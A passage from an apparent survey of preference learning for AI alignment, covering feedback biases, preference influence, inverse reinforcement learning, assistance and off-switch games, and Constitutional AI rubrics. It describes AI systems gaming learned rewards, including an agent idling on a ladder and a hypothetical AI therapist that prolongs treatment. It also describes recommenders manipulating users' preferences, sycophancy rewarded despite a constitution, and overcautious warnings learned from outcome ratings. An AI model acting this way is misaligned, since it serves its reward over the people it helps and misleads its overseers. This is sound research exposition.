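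Knowing the outcome also changes how people see the original decision. In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those who knew how the war ended thought that ending had been more likely than those who didn't know. Because of this *hindsight bias*, a baker whose shop failed when a rival opened next door may feel that the assistant should have predicted this. In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed a related *outcome bias*: people judged a decision to operate on a patient more harshly if the patient died, even though the risk was the same. Training on such ratings could teach an assistant to warn about every conceivable problem.

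Other biases make people too generous. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that people value an option more after choosing it, especially if their original preference was weak, and that they persist with failing projects they have already invested in. If the baker has put her savings into the shop, she may defend the advice because she followed it.

People's initial preferences can influence their ratings too. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or a chatbot, then assigned them a partner at random. People who talked to a chatbot rated it as more empathic if they had preferred one. An AI judge found no difference in the empathy of the chatbot's replies, so the gap probably came from the participants.

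Simulation avoids the problems of long-term memory because the rater reads about the outcome right after reading the advice. The rater still knows how things turned out, though, so outcome bias remains.

### Luck and late outcomes

A single outcome can make bad advice look good. Suppose that opening the shop has a 60% chance of earning the baker $20,000 and a 40% chance of losing her $100,000. On average she would lose $28,000, so the better advice is to wait, which costs nothing. But if raters compare one outcome of each piece of advice, opening the shop beats waiting 60% of the time. As with flattered raters, more comparisons of this kind only confirm the mistake. Raters need to see the size of the losses as well as their frequency. A simulation can help by playing out the same advice many times and showing raters the whole range of results.

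*Prospective Hindsight* (2026) describes a similar problem in AI agents that learn from results. An agent that succeeds by luck gets the same reward as one that succeeds by skill, and an overconfident failure is penalized no more than one the agent expected. The paper proposes that the training signal also depend on the gap between the agent's expectation and the result. For an adviser, that would mean recording its estimated probability of success in each case, then checking those estimates against the outcomes over many cases.

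Collecting enough real outcomes is difficult. By the usual statistical standards, telling advice that works 55% of the time from advice that works 50% of the time takes about 1,600 cases of each kind of advice. If each outcome takes two years to observe, the developer will probably have replaced the assistant before the results arrive.

Liang and colleagues calculate how much a rater can miss by looking only N steps ahead, assuming that a benefit one step later counts γ times as much, where γ is less than 1. Later events can change the comparison between two policies by at most γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference. With monthly steps and γ = 0.9, a rater who sees two years of outcomes can miss at most 7% of that difference. With γ = 0.99, which suits someone who cares about her later income almost as much as her present income, the limit is 78%. This hardly mattered in the shopping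 experiments, because everything that counted was known as soon as the buyer learned what the product could do.

A longer simulation covers more of what matters but is harder to get right. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a world model may not capture processes with many stages. The simulation also has to predict what the user will do. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) points out that a reasonable-looking description of a user can still fail to reproduce her behaviour. Its method simulates the user from the description, compares the result with a real conversation, and revises the description where the two differ.

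Replaying history is another way to avoid the wait. *ReLiveGym* (2026) runs AI agents through weeks of real events, and after each simulated day it adds their earlier commitments and the settled outcomes to their memory. One variant runs three agents at once and drops the weaker ones on days 2 and 7 to save money, which favours decisions that produce good results early. Replay works well for events that would have happened whatever the agent did, but no historical record shows how a particular shop would have done under different advice.

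### What if the system changes what people want?

Better simulations and larger samples could reduce all the problems above. Even then, the baker's preferences may have changed by the time anyone asks her, which is a deeper problem. If the assistant caused the change, her approval is weak evidence that it served her well.

Liang and colleagues' argument doesn't cover this case because they define utility using one set of preferences that stays fixed from the conversation to the final outcome. The independence condition prevents the assistant from distorting the simulated outcome, but it doesn't limit how the assistant may change what a real user wants from that outcome.

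Some preferences are fairly stable. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 people reread instructions for an ideal AI system that they had written about 22 months earlier, and 92% said the instructions still represented their preferences. Seeing their old answers may have encouraged them to agree, and broad wishes about how AI should behave may last longer than everyday preferences. The benchmark *HorizonBench* (2026) draws on a survey that questioned people before and after events in their lives. It gives each simulated life event a 15% chance of changing between two and five of a user's preferences. At that rate, about 80% of users would have at least one such change over ten events. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) argues that such shifts undermine training and evaluation that assume fixed goals.

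AI systems can also cause such changes. Shi and colleagues, working with OpenAI, had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (People could choose both.) The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among those assigned personal topics and fell by 1.2 points among those assigned non-personal topics. The researchers assigned topics at random, so this is good evidence that the personal conversations caused the shift. The comparison is based on what people said they would choose, so it does not show whether they talked less to friends. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a related effect from a three-week study.

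A system can shift people's priorities without recommending anything. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 people to advise someone facing a dilemma. Some first discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to support their thinking without favouring a choice. The rest read a fixed text that the same models had helped write. Those who had talked to a chatbot gave personal interests more weight relative to social ones than the readers did, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a standard questionnaire. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task.

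A temporary shift in priorities could still affect a decision the person makes while it lasts. Participants' opinions of the chatbot did not predict whose priorities shifted, so asking users whether they liked a system is a poor way to find out whether it influenced them.

### Which preferences should the system serve?

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) treat a person as having a different reward function in each state of mind. An AI system's actions can change the person's state of mind as well as the world. A designer then has to decide whether to use the person's reward function at the start, at each moment, or at the end.

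Their main example is Bob, whose recommender system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original views. The original Bob gives doing nothing 10 points and conspiracy content −100. The converted Bob gives doing nothing −100 and conspiracy content 100. Over three steps, the standards give these totals:

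| Whose preferences count | Never show the content | Always show it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial: Bob before the first step | 30 | −300 |
| Moment-by-moment: Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Final: Bob after the last step | 30 | 300 |

Bob's initial preferences imply that the system should never show him the content. His moment-by-moment preferences imply that it should, because he hates only the first exposure (−100) and enjoys the next two (+200). His final preferences support conversion most strongly, since the converted Bob approves of all three steps. Over two steps, never showing the content scores higher on his moment-by-moment preferences (20 to 0), but conversion still scores higher on his final preferences (200 to 20).

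Carroll and colleagues liken ordinary RLHF to the final standard, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. Asking people after the outcome is even closer to that standard, because the system has months to influence the person who will judge it. Perfect memory and an accurate account of the outcome would not help, because the converted Bob knows exactly what happened and is glad it did.

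The initial standard, which lets the original Bob decide, has its own problems, although most people would favor it. If Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would have to keep him one. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly warns that a system tied to people's past preferences becomes steadily more misaligned as circumstances change. The initial standard can even lead a system to change someone for the worse. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. Under the initial standard, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

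We can't tell from the payoffs alone which standard is right. Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same payoffs as Bob. She is tired and scrolling on the couch when a fitness app could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge now, but once she has exercised she will be glad of it and want more. Many people would let the app nudge Diana but would not let the recommender convert Bob, even though the two cases are mathematically the same.

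A designer could limit how far ahead the system plans, so that it gains nothing from slowly changing someone. This works for Bob under the moment-by-moment standard, where the system gains from conversion only from the third step. But some kinds of influence bring an immediate gain. Clickbait gets a click right away and reduces readers' trust in the site later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it.

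Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. The most cautious permits a policy only if every version of the person finds it at least as good as the system doing nothing. This standard protects Bob, but it also forbids Diana's app from ever nudging her. The examples are small and invented, so they show that each standard can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also point out that, even without a complete theory of how to do it, people manage to help friends whose preferences change.

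### Putting limits on influence

*Constructive Alignment*, which Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran presented at a workshop in January 2026, starts from the view that systems can't avoid influencing people's preferences. It proposes that a system improve a person's wellbeing, as best the system can estimate it, subject to five constraints. The person should be able to look back at the end and endorse how things went. The system should limit how much and how fast it changes her preferences. It should not increase conflict between her short-term wants and her deeper commitments, or make her factual beliefs less accurate. It should keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

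Endorsement at the end is a form of hindsight feedback, and on its own it would approve of Bob's conversion. The limit on influence is meant to prevent that. Let D(t) be the distance at time t between the preferences that a person is expected to have with the system and those she would have under some baseline. The system must satisfy

D(0) + D(1) + … + D(T) ≤ B, and D(t) ≤ δ at every step,

where B is the total influence allowed and δ is the most allowed at any one time.

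Shi and colleagues' results illustrate how this might work. If the measure is the share of people who would choose AI for personal issues, and the baseline is non-personal conversations, then personal conversations had moved that share by about 12.8 percentage points after 28 days. A limit of δ = 10 points would forbid them and a limit of 15 would allow them. A developer can't determine from the data which limit is right, because that depends on whether turning to AI is good for these people.

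Kanwal and Tran do not specify the limits, the distance measure or the baseline, and they have not tested the proposal on a working system. They also acknowledge that comparing a system's effects with no intervention is inadequate when a person is already on a harmful path, such as addiction, because she may need a large change. Somebody has to decide which changes count as improvements, whether that is the developer, the user in advance, or a group of citizens after deliberation.

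They suggest that the baseline should vary with the setting, so an educational system, for instance, might be compared with a human tutor. A designer could then allow Diana's app by comparing it with a human trainer, who would also nudge her, and block Bob's conversion by comparing his recommender with no recommender. Whether an influence is acceptable would depend on the baseline, and the formula doesn't determine which baseline to use.

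## Can preferences be inferred from what people do?

The methods covered so far ask people to judge what an AI system did. People's everyday choices also reveal something about what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses this evidence by looking for the reward that best explains a person's behaviour. It is called "inverse" because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds the behaviour that earns the most of it.

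This requires a model of how people choose. If the model assumed that people always pick the best option, a single slip would contradict it. Much IRL therefore assumes *noisy rationality*, meaning that people usually pick the better option and make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, give the usual formula, in which the probability of choosing option a is

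P(a) = exp(k × Q(a)) / [sum of exp(k × Q(b)) over every option b].

Q(a) is the total reward the person can expect from choosing a and acting as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting somewhat less. k measures how consistently the person chooses better options. At k = 0 she chooses at random, and at a very large k she almost always picks the best option. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in value multiplied by k.

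Suppose the baker makes her own croissant dough on 88 of 100 mornings and uses frozen dough on the other 12. Then k times the gap in value is ln(88/12), or about 2. The gap is 2 if k is 1 and 0.5 if k is 4. We can't tell from her choices which is right, but this matters little because every positive k ranks her own dough first. To predict choices in new situations, an algorithm can represent each option by features such as cost, hours and taste, then find the feature weights that make the recorded choices most likely.

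### One habit, opposite preferences

The example assumed that k is positive, so the baker tends to choose what she wants. Now suppose she works through her lunch break on 88 days out of 100. She may prefer working by 2 points and pursue her preferences fairly well (k = 1), or she may prefer a break by 2 points and tend to do the opposite of what she wants (k = −1). Both explanations predict 88 days. An assistant that accepted the first would book meetings over lunch, while one that accepted the second would keep the hour free.

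*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this problem is general. The paper models a person as a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's skill, biases and bad habits. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. Watching the baker in more situations doesn't help identify her reward, because reversing both the reward and the planner leaves every prediction unchanged.

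When theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a couple of minus signs, so the two accounts of the lunch habit are about equally simple. Some useless accounts are simpler than either, such as one in which the baker wants nothing and just happens to behave as she does. A sensible account has to include the details of her biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to specify the strength of this effect for each product.

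Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, without assumptions about the planner, no policy can guarantee a loss below half of the worst possible loss. For example, suppose an assistant knows that the baker prefers either work or a break by 2 points, but not which. If it keeps every lunch hour free, she may lose 2 points a day. If it keeps half of them free, she loses an average of 1 point a day whichever she prefers, and no other policy guarantees a smaller loss.

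Armstrong and Mindermann offer the part of their argument about sensible accounts only as a conjecture, because nobody has a formal definition of "sensible". They conclude that IRL needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that observation can't supply them. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is acting irrationally. Assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want would rule out a baker who does everything backwards. It wouldn't settle the question of her lunch breaks, because competent people have bad habits too. Asking her would help only if the algorithm also assumed that her answers were sincere and well informed.

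### How wrong can the model of choice be?

Skalse and Abate prove that an algorithm with roughly the right assumptions is not guaranteed to find roughly the right reward. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, if they rank all possible policies in the same order, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. If an algorithm is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future, the reward it finds is not guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the right one, and 0.5 is about the distance between unrelated rewards.

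Suppose an algorithm assumes that the baker values next year's money at 89% of this year's, when the true figure is 90%. She decides against refitting her shop. The algorithm could explain her choice with a reward that gives 1 point for doing nothing and, for the refit, −890 points now and +1,000 next year. At 89%, the refit is worth −890 + 890 = 0, so doing nothing is better. At her true rate, it is worth −890 + 900 = 10, so the refit she turned down would be better under the same reward.

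Small errors about the effects of actions cause the same problem. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery floor where someone trying to step right is equally likely to land straight to the right, diagonally up or diagonally down. One reward might give 1 point for each landing, and another −1 for the straight step and 2 for either diagonal. Both average 1 point, so they predict the same behaviour on this floor. On a dry floor, where the step always goes straight, the first rewards stepping right and the second penalises it. An error in k, by contrast, doesn't matter as long as k is positive, because the ranking stays the same.

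These are worst cases. The refit example depends on two large sums that nearly cancel. With −8.9 and +10 points, the same error would change the value of the refit by only 0.1 and keep the same order. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that an algorithm might avoid some failures if it considered only a limited set of rewards that still included the true one. In a longer study, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of choice caused large errors, but more accurate models reduced them.

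### When a means looks like an end

A common modelling error is to treat something people do for a later benefit as something they want for itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of a woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream. An assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes them, but look for a healthier ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and wants to stay healthy.

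Marklund and colleagues show that even a slight confusion of this kind can lead to the worst possible behaviour. Their example has three situations. In the baker's case, these could be an ordinary month, worth 0 points; a month of filling in loan forms, worth −1; and a month in which she receives a loan, worth 100. Each ordinary month has a 1% chance of leading to a month of forms. An assistant can then either submit the forms, which brings the loan and then a return to ordinary months, or keep her filling them in. Submitting them whenever possible earns an average of 0.97 points a month.

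The forms are valuable because they lead to the loan, so suppose the learned reward gives them 2 points a month instead of the true −1. Continuing to fill in forms then appears to earn 2 points a month, while submitting them now appears to earn an average of 1, because a long run of ordinary months follows each loan. An assistant trained on this reward would keep the baker filling in forms forever, which actually earns −1 point a month.

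Standard reward learning can produce this confusion even if people's judgements are sound. People comparing short clips may consider what each clip will probably lead to, as the regret model assumes, but the usual summed-reward method does not account for this. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps this way, the method learns the long-term value of each situation as if it were an immediate reward.

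The danger is greatest when the real goal is hard to reach repeatedly and an unrewarding step towards it is easy to repeat. Ibarz and colleagues saw this in 2018 with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder to get a key. Their agent, trained on a learned reward, stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive handwashing that keeps asking patients to hold off for a minute, never longer, because a cured patient would stop coming. Their theorem covers only the three-situation example, but the *Montezuma's Revenge* result shows that the problem occurs in trained systems.

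### More realistic models of choice

Some researchers have tried to improve the model of choice. Most IRL assumes that people discount the future at a constant rate, but psychologists find that *hyperbolic* discounting often fits better. Under one such rule, a payment is worth its amount divided by (1 + 0.2 × days of delay). Someone who follows it prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the later payment is worth only $92 to her now. If both payments are delayed by another 30 days, they are worth $14.29 and $15.28, so she prefers to wait for the larger one. No constant rate fits both choices. Evans and colleagues developed IRL for people who discount roughly in this way, and Singh and colleagues did the same for risk-averse and risk-seeking people. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the model of choice from data and ran into serious practical difficulties.

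*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani et al., 2025) models the shortcuts people use when deciding which of two patients should receive a kidney. In earlier interviews, some people cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others counted how many features favoured each patient and chose the one with more. The model therefore splits each decision into two stages. A learned rule first edits each feature, for example by turning the number of dependents into "none" or "some". A fixed rule, such as the Bradley–Terry formula, then combines the edited features into a choice. If one patient has three dependents and another has one, the edited values are equal and the choice depends on other features. A model that multiplied the number of dependents by a weight would favour the first patient.

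On kidney decisions, these models predicted people's choices at least as well as earlier ones, and their rules are easier to inspect. But even an accurate rule doesn't show whether the person endorses it. Someone who treats a patient with three dependents the same as a patient with one may believe that the extra dependents don't strengthen the patient's claim, or may just be saving effort. A system should keep the rule in the first case and perhaps drop it in the second. This is the planner problem again.

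### Systems that know they are uncertain

Another approach is to build a system that stays uncertain about what the person wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes what is now usually called an *assistance game*, played by a person and a robot. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the person's preferences, but only the person knows those preferences. The robot starts with a probability for each possible set of preferences and updates these probabilities as it watches her. It learns to satisfy her desires without adopting them as its own. For example, if she wants coffee in the morning, it should learn to bring her some.

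The person also has a reason to teach the robot. In one example, she makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. On her own, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. If the robot assumes she is acting as if she were alone, it will then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, she loses 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Ordinary IRL assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them, but someone who knows a robot is watching can do better by acting differently.

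Uncertainty also gives a system a reason to accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues analyse a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person stop it. Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to send the baker's loan application. Sending it is worth 10 points if it helps her and −20 if it harms her, and not sending it is worth 0. The table shows how the assistant's best choice depends on its confidence that sending the application will help and on how often she makes the wrong decision when it asks.

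| Assistant's estimate that sending will help | Value of sending without asking | Value of asking if she never errs | Asking is better if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% of the time |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 10% of the time |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | never |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a fully rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action would help or harm. The benefit disappears when the robot is certain which it would do. It can also disappear when the person is unreliable, and sometimes it should. For example, a self-driving car shouldn't let a toddler travelling alone switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error.

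The more serious danger is that the system becomes certain of something false. A system normally becomes less uncertain as it learns, but it can only consider possibilities that its designers included. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) reports that a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about obeys less than it should, while one with extra, irrelevant features obeys more. If an assistant's model covered the baker's profits and hours but not her attachment to her neighbourhood, it might treat her refusal to move the shop as a mistake. Assistance games also need a model of how people choose, so they share the problems of IRL.

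### Building houses in Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games, because a system has to plan for every set of preferences the person might have. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made the calculation much faster and relaxed the assumption that the person is rational. Even so, earlier studies used fewer than 20 possible goals.

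Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, designed a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of Minecraft, but only the person can see the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns a point, and each incorrect one loses a point. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because an assistant that doesn't know the plan usually gets blocks wrong. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, then uses those predictions to plan.

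The researchers needed a simulated person to train with, and they compared eight. Two of these had learned to build by maximising reward, one of them in a way close to noisy rationality. Both predicted real people's actions poorly and finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, when real people finished 25%. Assistants trained with these two performed worst. The best simulated people combined planning with imitation of real players, using only 18 recorded sessions from five people. With one of these, the assistants performed as follows on new houses:

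| Assistant | House completed | Building actions by the simulated person | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen real people then built a house alone and with each of three helpers, in varying order. On a five-point scale for helpfulness, they rated the imitation-trained assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and an expert human 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

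This is good evidence that assistance games can work even when there are very many possible goals, and that a realistic model of the person matters. It doesn't show that assistance games work better than RLHF, because Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero only with imitation. They left out RLHF because raters would struggle to judge single moves, such as a step to the left. The players also had an exact plan in front of them, whereas the baker may not know what she wants from her shop.

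Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way. A language model would play a user with a task that the chatbot can't see, so the chatbot would have a reason to ask questions before answering. The hidden goal would be a written description of the task, and another language model would judge whether the conversation had achieved it. The chatbot would get no reward for fooling the simulated user, but it could still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

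## Can written principles stand in for preferences?

If the baker wants accounts that hide a debt from her bank, her ratings, her later satisfaction and her behaviour all count in favour of producing them. To prevent this, a developer can write a rule that the system should not help anyone deceive a lender. But training requires applying that rule to thousands of individual answers, and developers now often use a language model to do this.

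### How Constitutional AI works

The best-known method is Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022 to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They replaced those labels with a model that applied 16 short principles, which they called a constitution.

Training begins with a model that has been trained to be helpful whatever the request, so it might well produce the baker's doctored accounts. The researchers show it a random principle and ask it to criticise its answer. It might write that the accounts would mislead the bank. They then ask it to revise the answer accordingly, and repeat both steps with other principles. Finally, they train a model to imitate the revised answers.

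The next stage, often called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, works like RLHF with a model as the rater. The policy writes two answers to a request, and a feedback model estimates the probability that each one fits a given principle better. If it puts 80% on answer A, the reward model learns to predict 80%, which in the Bradley–Terry formula means scoring A higher by ln(80/20), or about 1.4 points. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were almost always close to 0% or 100%. Bai and colleagues got better results by keeping them between 40% and 60%, which limits the gap in scores to about 0.4 points. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

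The policy therefore still trains against a learned score and can still overoptimise it. A feedback model now chooses between the answers instead of a human rater who may be tired or flattered, but the model may have learned similar biases from its own training.

### What a written standard adds

Developers have since written longer documents. Claude's earlier constitution relied more on explicit principles and guardrails than on situational judgement, according to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). Its replacement, *Claude's Constitution* by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), lists several Claude models among its contributors. In an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss how Anthropic uses this 20,000-word document in both supervised and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, combines general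 principles such as "assume best intentions" with specific rules and worked examples.

Written principles can record the reasons that comparisons leave out, such as people's need for accurate information before they borrow money. The developer can also revise one sentence without collecting thousands of new comparisons, but the change has no effect until the developer trains the system on it or includes it in the system's instructions.

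Publishing the text lets outsiders compare it with what the system does. Anthropic calls the constitution the final authority on its vision for Claude, and acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may fall short of it. The public can also help write such a document. Publication and public input don't settle what the words mean in a particular case. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also objects that plain text lacks the structure to separate values from other signals.

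### Scoring two answers with a rubric

A rubric makes a standard more specific by turning it into a list of criteria. A judge model scores an answer on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum of the scores. Here is an invented rubric for the baker's request, with scores from 0 to 3:

| Criterion | Weight | Candid reply | Gushing reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds errors that matter | 3 | 3 | 0 |
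| Explains itself clearly | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Is needlessly harsh | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Tells her what she wants to hear | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **11** | **0** |

The candid reply gets 9 + 4 − 2 = 11 points. The gushing reply gets 6 for clarity and loses 6 for flattery, for a total of 0. If the weight on flattery were +2 instead of −2, the gushing reply would win 12 to 11, even though both replies' scores on each feature would be the same. A constitution that discourages flattery implies that this weight should be negative but doesn't specify its size.

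Rubrics can also reward length. Suppose a rubric gives 2 points for each of ten business risks that a reply mentions and never subtracts any. A short reply that identifies the one fatal problem earns 2 points, while a ten-page reply that covers every risk earns 20. Penalizing padding would change this, but it risks bias substitution, since the analysis by Lamparth and colleagues covers rubric scores too.

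### A reward for sycophancy despite the constitution

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built a much larger rubric from Claude's constitution. Claude Opus 4.7 divided the text into 329 criteria, each with a definition, a scoring scale and a quotation from the source. The researchers had the model separate behaviours that might need different weights. For example, it replaced one criterion for political balance with two, which score how fully an answer argues the left-leaning case and how fully it argues the right-leaning case. A single scale would have given the same score to an answer that argued both cases and one that argued neither.

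Sycophancy had to be scored differently because praise may be deserved. The judge compared the answer with a new one to the same request, with any sign of the user's opinion removed from the request. If the assessment changed between the two answers, the original scored higher for sycophancy.

To find starting weights, the researchers had three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, rank sets of answers under the constitution's guidance and score them on 89 criteria that varied enough to be useful. They then fitted the weights that best predicted each model's rankings from its scores. The weight on sycophancy was negative for GPT-OSS, near zero for Qwen and positive for Gemma. Gemma had ranked sycophantic answers higher than their other scores would predict, although the constitution discourages sycophancy. Sycophantic answers may share some other quality that the rubric missed,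 so the positive weight doesn't prove that sycophancy itself raised Gemma's rankings, but training on Gemma's fitted reward would still encourage sycophancy.

This preference would be hard to see in an ordinary reward model, but here the researchers could read its weight and change it. They made the weight increasingly negative, picked the highest-scoring answer to each training request from a fixed set, and trained the models to imitate those answers. They then had each model rate the same piece of writing for a user who liked it and for a user who didn't. The gap between the two ratings fell substantially for all three models. The training covered poems and mathematical solutions, but the gap also fell for arguments. Some of the gap remained even under strong penalties, partly because the judge sometimes gave the more sycophantic answer a lower sycophancy score.

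A more general precaution is to fix the signs in advance, so that a criterion for bad behaviour cannot add to the reward. Gaebler and colleagues found that this gave similar results. The choice of criteria can also keep a bias out. In another experiment, they altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Policies trained with standard reward models picked up the bias, while policies trained with the rubric changed little. The rubric recorded whether a model treated men and women differently but not which group benefited, so it could not directly reward stereotypes.

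Changing the weights also exposed a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness that the constitution doesn't resolve. As the researchers raised the weight on fulfilling requests, answers became more helpful but also more harmful. The rubric lets a developer adjust the balance between the two, but someone still has to decide what that balance should be.

The study is good evidence that developers can find and correct a specific unwanted incentive. It doesn't show how the rubric would perform under reinforcement learning, because the researchers only selected among existing answers. They cite work by Mahmoud and colleagues showing that optimisation can exploit rubric rewards with hand-set weights. Developers also have no weight to correct for any behaviour missing from the list.

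### How consistently do models apply the same text?

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for conflicts in OpenAI's Model Spec. They used language models to write more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one request, a user who is about to address a board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will cut IT costs by 50%.

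Five OpenAI models answered samples of these requests, and three judge models checked the answers against the full Model Spec. By majority verdict, all five answers broke the rules for 1.1% of requests chosen at random, 0.7% of requests on which the OpenAI models gave similar answers, and 9.7% of those on which they differed most. When all five answers break the rules, there may be no answer that follows the rules.

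Five failures don't prove that the principles contradict each other, since the models may share a fault. The researchers therefore read individual cases and found conflicts. Some requests were for information that could be dangerous but also had plausible research uses. Answering risked breaking the safety rules, while refusing broke the rule to assume good intentions. The percentages don't measure how often ordinary users run into such conflicts, because the researchers designed the requests to provoke them.

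The judges often disagreed. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% as problematic, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged about 36%. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, with an average of 72%. Judges flagging answers at random at these rates would agree 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, the usual measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore (72 − 52)/(100 − 52), or about 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement.

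Many of the disagreements came from the wording of the Model Spec. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the assistant supplied one. o3 accepted the answer because nothing in it was false, but Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out well-established theories broke the requirement to be factual. A developer who trained on these verdicts would get a different assistant depending on the judge, even under the same Model Spec.

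A list of principles also needs a way to combine them. Suppose the principles are to be accurate, encouraging and brief, and the candid reply is more accurate but the gushing one is more encouraging and shorter. A majority vote among the principles then picks the gushing reply, while a rule that puts accuracy first picks the candid one.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. They used language models to infer principles from three sets of preference data, then applied them in different ways. A model that saw the whole list of principles picked the same answer as a majority vote among them only 73% of the time. Filtering out poor principles and rewriting vague ones raised this to 78%. When two different models applied a single principle and both considered it relevant, they agreed on which answer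 it favoured 73% of the time, while a model agreed with itself about 81% of the time. The principles were machine-written guesses at people's reasons, so a carefully drafted constitution might do better.

### Can developers make the text clearer?

Legal systems have long had ways to deal with vague rules. Under the American "void for vagueness" doctrine, courts can strike down a criminal law that people can't reasonably understand, and agencies write detailed regulations to fill in broad statutes. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that AI training mostly lacks such mechanisms and proposes borrowing them. Developers could refine a rule until different judges apply it consistently, or remove it if it stays too vague.

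They would first need to measure vagueness. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, do this by asking raters whether a rule permits particular cases. If x is the average judgement that the rule permits a case, from 0 to 1, its ambiguity in that case is

4 × x × (1 − x).

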